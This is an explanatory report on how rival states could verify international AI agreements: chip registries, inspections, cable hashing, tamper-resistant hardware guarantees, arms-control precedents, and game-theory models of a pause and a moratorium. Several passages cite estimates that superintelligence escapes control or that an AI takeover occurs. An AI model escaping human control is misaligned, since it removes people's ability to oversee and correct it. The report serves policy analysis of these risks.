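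### What inspectors would need to see

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model unless both approve. To check compliance, each has to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are, what they are running and what the other's researchers are doing.

Chips are the natural place to start checking, because few companies can make advanced ones, while anyone can copy an algorithm onto a small drive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms supply the fast memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register new chips as they leave the production line.

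Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total.

Even when inspectors know where chips are, they can't easily tell from outside the building whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Researchers also matter, because they can develop better training methods that make a fixed limit on computing operations too loose, even if every operation is counted correctly.

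How much an inspector has to see depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the other state has to establish |
|---|---|
| **No training run above 10²⁶ operations** | where all large groups of chips are and what each computed |
| **Safety tests before release** | that the tested model is the released one and the results are genuine |
| **Use only in approved data centres** | where every copy of the model is |
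| **Slower research on training methods** | what researchers try, even in small experiments |

### One inspection from start to finish

Most proposals borrow from nuclear inspection. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its inspectors check the declarations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists their methods: records of material as it moves through a plant, visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an AI version might work for a state with two million AI chips in 40 data centres.

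A state first declares its data centres, the chips in each and the work they do. Inspectors can then check whether every entry is correct and whether anything is missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, bases its scheme on such declarations.

Next, inspectors visit the data centres and compare serial numbers with the list. They can check a random sample instead of all two million chips. If 1% of the chips were not where A says they are, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were missing, the inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance of finding one. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals can show whether anyone has moved the chips. IAEA inspectors also check the design of nuclear plants for hidden rooms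 or pipes, sometimes during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

States could start these visits almost immediately, according to the March 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks advanced AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspections as ready for use, but says they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. An auditor could avoid some travel by directing a video tour of the building, one of the methods that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers for American chips sold abroad. Trying the methods on exports first would give governments practice before an international agreement depended on them.

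A keeps records of what the chips computed, and inspectors check a sample by repeating the work on computers that both sides trust. The inspectors also need to know that A didn't change the records afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device turns the data that passes through it into hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. Anyone who has the data can recompute its hash, but recovering the data from the hash is impractical.

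B receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and A must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to B. If A has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is. A splitter in the optical cable lets A see everything that goes to B, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device covers only the cables it is attached to, and other checks are needed to establish whether the declared work obeyed the rules.

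Inspectors can also check whether the declared work accounts for the power that the chips used, but such measurements are imprecise. Suppose they can account for 95% of A's computing, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In one data centre with 50,000 chips, the unexplained 5% would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Across all 40 data centres, it equals the work of 100,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days if they worked together. A percentage gap that is acceptable in each data centre may therefore be too large for the whole country, though the acceptable size also depends on how fast B could respond.

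A physical limit on how much data chips can exchange could reduce this uncertainty. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers send out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the survey that MIRI's summary condenses, suggests restricting the data that can enter or leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still serve customers, but training a large model across them would be very inefficient. Inspectors would need access to the building that houses the chips, but not to any code.

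The last step is to look for data centres that A has not declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly accounted for Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. AI inspectors could similarly check every declared data centre and miss the undeclared ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that the search for data centres is the part most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. If nobody is trying to hide them, satellites can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more of them. One estimate gives 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide,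 but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a state is actively hiding its data centres, inspectors can't rule out even sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so satellites offer some protection against runs of that size.

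An odd finding may have an innocent explanation, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the site, and demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. The IAEA reports apparent nuclear violations to the UN Security Council and leaves the penalty to governments.

### Six layers of evidence

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspection is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, a careful state would cheat in a hidden one and face a 20% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent checks on every part of the problem. They group these checks into six layers.

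| Layer | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | which models, data and code the chips ran | current chips are not secure enough, and the inspecting state may distrust their makers |
| **Network taps** | the data that chips exchange | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of declared work** | whether the computing adds up | measurements are imprecise |
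| **Whistleblower programmes** | anything that staff know and report | few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| **Interviews with staff** | contradictions and slips | some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | activity that the other state does not admit | outsiders may be unable to check the evidence |

Taps and sensors are separate from the chips and can come from suppliers the inspecting state trusts, which makes up for a weakness in relying on chips to report on themselves. The chips' own records, if secure, can provide information that a power meter cannot. Existing chips in unknown places have no taps or meters, but staff and intelligence agencies may know about these chips. Human sources also make the technical checks more reliable, because a state that wanted to tamper with the devices would need people to do it, and some of them might disclose it.

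Human sources are most useful for detecting violations in large projects, where more people could report them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would report it. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18%. Baker and colleagues expect human sources to become less useful as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

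Extra layers of verification help less if they miss the same violations. Three layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss 12.5% if their failures were independent, but 50% if they all missed the same ones. For example, a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Baker and colleagues doubt that the three technical layers could withstand a determined state without substantial research progress. An early agreement would thus have to rely mostly on the human layers, and nobody knows how well they would work.

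### Guarantees in the hardware

The owner of a chip could prove what it computed by letting inspectors look inside, but the inspectors would also see the owner's secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the inspector's job to a device called a flexHEG. The device includes a small separate computer, the guarantee processor, which sits between an AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure protects the chip and the processor from interference.

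The device attests to facts about the chip's work by signing statements with a secret key stored inside the enclosure. It could attest to the chip's approximate location, the number of operations used to train a model, or the model's score on an agreed safety test. Devices can also combine their records. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10²¹ operations in a training run, their devices can jointly attest that the total is below 10²⁶ without revealing to B that it is 8 × 10²⁵, or anything about how the model works.

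Encryption protects the data as it travels between devices. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its keys so that the intruder cannot use them to read the data or sign false statements.

Some of the components exist. Nvidia and other companies have developed confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, according to Baker and colleagues, but they expect attackers to be able to break current versions.

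A device that only verifies would let state A start a forbidden training run, but A could not then produce an honest statement that it had complied. A device that enforces the rule would block the run. Petrie and colleagues see a use for enforcement against terrorists who don't care about punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. But automatic enforcement gives power to whoever controls the rules. For example, if the device needed an update every three months to keep working and state B had to approve each one, B could disable A's chips in a crisis by withholding approval. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve each rule so that no one state could impose its wishes on the rest. The system would still need a fallback for when those states can't agree.

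Enforcement also requires stronger protection against tampering than verification does. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that an enclosure used for verification needs only to show afterwards that someone has tampered with it, while one used for enforcement has to disable the chip before the tampering succeeds.

The full system did not exist when they wrote. Engineers still had to develop an enclosure that could resist tampering by a government, an openly documented processor that rival states could examine, and software that could reliably recognise what a chip is computing.

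Rival states would also have to trust the finished product. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three approaches. The states could together examine an existing design or create a new one, or each could supply a processor for a device that locks if the processors' outputs differ. They would also test a random sample from the factory. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, a sample of one in every thousand would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

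Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the system into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding a device to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think one such design could be ready and tested in under two years, though installation would take longer.

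The sources contain more information about what cost increases buyers might tolerate than about what the devices would cost. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers would accept an increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required the devices, and 20% with high-level political support. On a $10 billion order of chips, those increases would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

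Even perfect hardware would leave some questions unanswered. A device may be able to detect that a model is searching for flaws in a computer network, but it can't detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

### When openness endangers the inspected state

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman generalize the conflict between inspection and secrecy in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack it. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely show, the two can't agree, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

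Suppose state A has ten missile bases, and state B suspects that one of them holds forbidden missiles but doesn't know which. B will sign only if inspectors have at least a 60% chance of finding the missiles, so the inspectors have to visit six bases chosen at random. B also learns from each visit how to destroy that base. To deter an attack, A needs five bases that B can't easily destroy, so it can't allow more than five visits. If inspectors could count the missiles without learning anything that would help B attack, A could let them visit all ten bases.

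One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, where inspectors had a UN mandate to eliminate the country's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed them for years, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this largely to its fear that inspections would expose the regime to attack. The fear had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American and British forces had bombed some of those services' buildings in December 1998.

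The United States and Russia partly solved the problem of checking each other's nuclear weapons without exposing secrets. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout. These inspections worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, which both sides were willing to reveal. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

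Hashes, confidential computing and flexHEGs could let inspectors check AI systems without seeing their secrets, as the covers did with warheads. This would address the objection to inspectors that Chatham House attributes to China. The need for secrecy is even greater with AI than with warheads, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself.

These methods protect the contents of declared computers, but a state that declares its data centres also reveals their locations, which a rival could bomb in a war. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is only partly reassuring, because both countries also had missile submarines whose positions they kept secret, whereas data centres stay in one place.

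Encryption doesn't help with the search for undeclared sites either. Inspectors may need to enter a military or intelligence building to check that it contains no AI chips, and they may see things there unrelated to AI. The host country can escort them and cover other equipment, as in missile base inspections, but covering more equipment makes it harder for inspectors to rule out hidden chips.

Even a yes-or-no test result can endanger the state being tested. Suppose a confidential test certifies that state A's best model can't break into a well-defended network. State B learns nothing about the model's code or weights, but it learns that A can't retaliate with that model if B attacks A's networks.

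States also have to believe that the monitoring devices will not be used to spy on them or disrupt their computers. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs, strict limits on what the devices can transmit, and permission for the host to take apart a random sample of them. If engineers can make all this secure, it should solve Coe and Vaynman's problem fairly well for commercial data centres, whose main secrets are weights, code and customers' data. It would help much less with military AI or the search for hidden sites.

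### What states could check now and in five years

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately make the problem difficult. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work. Their conclusions differ by the kind of agreement:

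| Agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge or chips** | verifiable, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | the same |
| **Pool resources for a common goal** | verifiable | verifiable |
| **Detect AI emergencies and respond to them** | not verifiable | perhaps |
| **Regulate computing in data centres** | not verifiable | verifiable |
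| **Regulate AI weapons** | to a very limited extent | to a limited extent |

The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions is closest to the last row. Weapons move around, and no army wants a rival to examine the software that controls them. For data centres, Harack and colleagues envisage simple monitoring hardware at each site, plus a shared data centre that both sides secure and that can check confidential records.

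Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic about the near future. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the methods they survey require years of research, but inspectors with enough access to data centres can often replace devices that don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, however, whereas Harack and colleagues want methods that would work even for highly secret computing. They therefore disagree about what is possible today more because they assume different levels of access than because they disagree about the technology.

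In March 2026, MIRI still thought that chips needed better protection against tampering before they could reliably report their location. It also said that AI capabilities were advancing faster than evaluators could test them. A state might therefore prove that its model had passed an agreed test without proving that the model was safe.

These reports share authors, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Scher, Miles Brundage and Onni Aarne all contributed to the Oxford report. Scher also contributed to the MIRI survey, Brundage to the RAND paper, and Aarne to the flexHEG proposals. None of the technical schemes has been tested against a government trying to defeat it.

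When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, the five years of serious effort had hardly begun. They found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. At the H100 price they use, the total would buy at most 470 of those chips.

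## How much checking a pause between rival states would need

Inspectors who would miss many breaches can still prevent some, because a government that fears discovery may decide not to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to work out how good the checking has to be, how much of it governments would pay for, and how long an agreement could last on those terms. Gan applies the model to proposals such as Plan A, a scenario that Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040.

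### Four outcomes and their values

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind, and each can pause or advance. In each cell, the leader's value comes first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These values come from simpler assumptions. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control, the advantage that advanced AI would give it, at another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control, so surviving is worth 3. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one races and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

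- Cooperation is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- A breakout that the rival doesn't answer is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A contested race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- Waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspection both countries race. Inspection can change that because a country that learns of a breakout in time can restart its own development, and both countries then get the contested-race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

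### Two limits on monitoring

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings inspectors would make per month during a breakout. At m = 0.05, for example, the average wait for a finding would be 20 months. If the follower refuses the proposal, the two countries race. If it accepts, each country pays 27 × m for the monitoring in advance and then decides in private whether to keep to the pause.

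A finding helps only if it comes within the response window, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives in 12 months is e^(−12m). On average, a breakout is therefore worth

3.2 × e^(−12m) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−12m)).

Compliance is worth 2.5. The cost of monitoring doesn't affect the comparison, because a country has paid it either way. Compliance is at least as good as a breakout when

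m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / 12 ≈ 0.032.

That is the least monitoring that deters a breakout. Willingness to join sets a maximum. A country that refuses gets 1.0, so it joins only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, which means

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056.

An agreement is possible only if the level of monitoring needed for deterrence is no higher than the highest level both countries will accept. In this example, it is lower. At a level of 0.032, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 from racing.

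Deterrence requires more monitoring when the response window is shorter. With a window of w months, it requires 0.383/w findings a month, where 0.383 is the logarithm in the formula above. This rate stays within the 0.056 limit only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

### What a deterred country could still do

At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a breakout, and one at the start of the pause would succeed 68% of the time because they would not find it within the window. This is enough to deter a government that decides by average payoff, because a successful breakout gains it only 0.7 over compliance while a failed one loses it 1.5. But a government that overrates its own secrecy, or wants control more than its rival realises, may try anyway and will probably succeed.

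Making a breakout unlikely to succeed takes far more checking than making it unattractive. To hold its chance of success to 10%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month. Each would have to give up 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even at 0.056 findings a month, the highest rate either will accept, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

Monitoring also doesn't rule out a race. If the leader expects the follower to break out whatever happens, racing is worth 1.0 to the leader. Pausing with the minimum level of monitoring is worth only about 0.73 on average, because the leader will probably learn of the breakout too late. Both countries racing therefore remains an equilibrium even with the agreement and inspections in place. At best, monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both countries pausing is also an equilibrium.

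Gan notes that both countries prefer the least monitoring that works. At that level, 0.032, compliance is as good as cheating only for a country that is certain its rival will comply. If monitoring rises to 0.05 and the payoffs stay the same, compliance is the better choice for any country that is more than about 43% sure its rival will comply. The increase raises each country's cost from 0.86 to 1.35, but governments that distrust each other would have good reason to accept it.

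### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue to add chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day.

The follower does not catch up twice as fast, because at first 81% of its progress comes from the leader's methods, through what Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion doesn't grow with the follower's computing power, and it shrinks as the gap closes, which is why the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. Closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which gets faster with every month of the pause.

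| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, when the two limits on monitoring meet. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would lose 1.8 under the agreement and gain only 1.5, so both would rather race. Plan A's pause lasts well beyond that point, to 60 months.

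The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause with no visible sign, since its best model is still as far behind the leader's after two years as it was on the first day. A fixed standard of inspection can therefore become useless. If inspectors need ten months to find a breakout, they would find it in time at the start of the pause, but a year later they would find it more than a month after the follower had caught up.

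### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the date for other assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Window needed (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6.9 | month 18.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research, with verification** | 5.4 | month 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 3.4 | at least month 31.8 |
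| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | 13.8 | it can't start |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 6.9 | month 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 6.9 | month 10.9 |
| **The leader expects 55% of the control in a race** | 8.9 | month 10.8 |
| **The follower has as much computing power as the leader** | 6.9 | it can't start |

Safety research continues during the pause, but Gan assumes that the follower's research adds knowledge at only half the leader's usual rate. If the follower matched that rate, the simulated chance of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause and the development that follows would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more valuable. The extra months disappear if checking the safety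 research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

If restarting takes two months, the window needed is still 6.9 months, but the leader has two fewer months available. The follower would therefore have to be at least 8.9 months from catching up, which is true only until month 10.9.

With monitoring at half price, the game stops describing the choice at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because from then on the pause will end before a cheating state could catch up. That month therefore does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

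More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with such a follower could start only if monitoring were cheaper. If the two were also equal in capability, any secret progress would immediately put the side that cheated ahead, so whether cooperation could start, and how long it could last, would depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead were 12 months, but it could never start if a decisive lead were six months.

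### What depends on the chosen numbers

The two limits on monitoring exist for any payoffs ranked in the same order, provided that findings are always true. Under any such payoffs, both countries could also still race after signing. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra, but the two limits are simple enough to check by hand.

The structure also implies a shrinking window, but only if the computing power available for a breakout keeps growing. An agreement could try to prevent that growth by having inspectors register new chips as they leave the factory, which would limit a hidden programme to the chips it already had. Plan A claims that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with projects in the open, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary for a podcast. But a government could also break out by switching declared data centres from serving customers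 to secret training, and those data centres would still be growing.

A hidden programme might not need many chips. In Gan's example, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If the leader had ten million chips, 1.7% would be 170,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but not impossible, to hide. They estimate that around a million chips can't be traced to an owner, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster. A 32% chance of finding such a programme within a year seems achievable, but finding it within six months, as the agreement would later require, is much harder.

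Gan chose the numbers behind these dates for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Under the same formulas, the last date would fall to about month 14 if control were worth 5 instead of 4, and would be about month 30 if it were worth 3. The speed of AI progress affects the date less. When Gan doubles the time AI takes to go from automating coding to surpassing the best human experts, from 18 months to 36, the date moves only to month 19.1.

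The price of monitoring is just as uncertain. Gan's price of 27 is not in any currency, but at that price the minimum level of monitoring would cost more than half of what each country gains from cooperating. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for verifying Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, cost is unlikely to prevent an agreement. However, Gan's price covers only resources and leaves out the danger that inspection exposes a country to attack.

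Two other assumptions matter more than they seem to. Gan counts a breakout as a success once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the top level of capability first, in month 39.6. The breakout helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, such as for an attack or a threat. Gan also assumes that neither country's AI is dangerous once one country reaches the top level. On that assumption, a 24-month pause that both countries keep reduces the simulated chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the follower instead keeps developing AI that is dangerous, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

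### Penalties and false alarms

The only punishment in Gan's game is the rival's restart, and countries that comply never suffer it. Suppose instead that the agreement adds a penalty F, such as a fine, and that inspectors sometimes accuse a country that has complied. To keep the example simple, we assume that a false accusation brings the penalty but doesn't end the pause.

If inspectors catch 20% of breakouts in time and inspections lower each country's payoff by about 0.5, inspections alone won't deter a breakout. Before subtracting the 0.5, a breakout is worth 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.76, compared with 2.5 for complying. If a country caught breaking out suffers a penalty F, and a complying country suffers it by mistake with probability q, the penalty deters a breakout when (0.2 − q)F is at least 0.26. But a country that means to comply will join only if its expected payoff, 2.5 − 0.5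 − qF, is at least the 1.0 it would get by staying out.

| Chance that a complying country is penalised | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty at which it would join |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.3 | no limit |
| **5%** | 1.7 | 20 |
| **15%** | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| **18%** | 13 | 5.6 |

Larger penalties make cheating less attractive, but they also make membership riskier for a country that intends to comply. In the last row, no penalty both deters cheating and keeps compliant countries in the agreement. With a 15% error rate, doubling the penalty from 6 to 12 would drive out the countries that intend to comply.

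Better detection can deter breakouts without putting countries off joining, as penalties do. If a new instrument caught 40% of breakouts at the same cost as the old monitoring, a breakout would be worth only 2.32, so no penalty would be needed and a complying country would lose nothing from the change. Buying more of the old monitoring to reach 40% would cost each country 1.15, however, and a high enough cost also puts countries off joining. Fewer false alarms would make joining safer and reduce the penalty needed for deterrence.

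### A moratorium without inspectors

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, states may choose to pause even though nobody inspects them. This May 2026 preprint asks when a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work, would serve a state's own interest. Two states each decide once whether to race or to pause until development is as safe as they can make it. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both. The outcome depends on four variables:

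- The capability gap is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a small advantage counts for less.

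If the rival pauses, a state does best by pausing too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the chance that the rival would win if both paused. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, q is one half and the threshold is about 1.6. Below that, both race. Above it, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Pausing becomes easier to sustain if winning matters less or the technology is more uncertain. With W at 0.7, or with σ at 0.2, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

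A moratorium can therefore serve both states' interests only if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and it is unclear whether they do. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 executive order and the Bletchley summit. Most of that evidence predates the Trump administration, which revoked the order. Two of the paper's seven writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

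The 15% risk is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, the same formula would put the threshold for equal rivals at 2.9 instead of 1.6. The model also assumes that both states view the cost the same way and cannot respond to each other.

The two models differ on whether a wide gap helps. In Gan's, it gives the leader time to respond to a breakout. In the moratorium model, it gives the weaker state a reason to race. If the stronger state would win 90% of the time when both pause, the weaker one can raise its own chance from 10% to about 33% by racing alone, and it will pause only if C is at least 3.7. Both effects could be real, so widening the lead might make an agreement easier to defend but harder to reach.

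The models also differ on how greater danger affects a pause. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the AI race could create conditions for cooperation. In the moratorium model, a worse catastrophe always favours pausing, but in Gan's game greater danger also weakens the threat that sustains the agreement.

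Gan's simulations start from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed "for the sake of example". With two countries racing, Gan's simulated chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the follower broke out of the pause, the leader could restart development to win back a share of control worth 2, but with only a 20% chance of surviving. The average gain of 0.4 is less than the extra 0.6 that development costs, so the leader would rather keep waiting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat to restart works only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead, the threat works from the first day, but each country gains so little from cooperation that, at the baseline price,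 they would stop paying for inspectors within the first week.

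## Inducements to join and penalties for breaking away

A state that stays outside an AI agreement can benefit from the members' caution without being cautious itself, which economists call free-riding. Suppose ten states consider a limit on AI development. Each state that accepts it gives up 4 and reduces a shared risk by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten. If all ten accept, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. A state that then leaves gets 9, because it saves 4 and loses only the 1 it gained from its own restraint. If all ten reason this way, none accepts the limit and each gets 0.

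Members can change that calculation by sharing a club good (a benefit outsiders can't have) or by penalizing outsiders. In the example, the club good and the penalty together have to be worth more than 3.

Countries outside an agreement can also undo what its members achieve, because they may continue development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

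### How the ozone treaty drew everyone in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits ozone-damaging chemicals, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agreed to stop buying these chemicals from non-members, then to stop selling the chemicals to them, and then to stop importing goods from them that contained the chemicals. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers.

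The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India still refused to join until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

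The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's trade limits changed the game countries were playing. Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out of the treaty but loses 2 for every tenth of its trade that is with members. It does better to join once members account for more than half of its trade, and each country that joins increases the loss to those still outside. The choice becomes a stag hunt, a game in which countries mainly need to know that enough others will join. The treaty helped assure them of this by taking effect only once it had at least 11 members that together used two thirds of the chemicals it controlled.

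Barrett also stresses that the threat to restrict trade was credible. Once most countries had joined, members gained by carrying it out, since this kept production from moving to non-members. They rarely had to, because almost every country joined.

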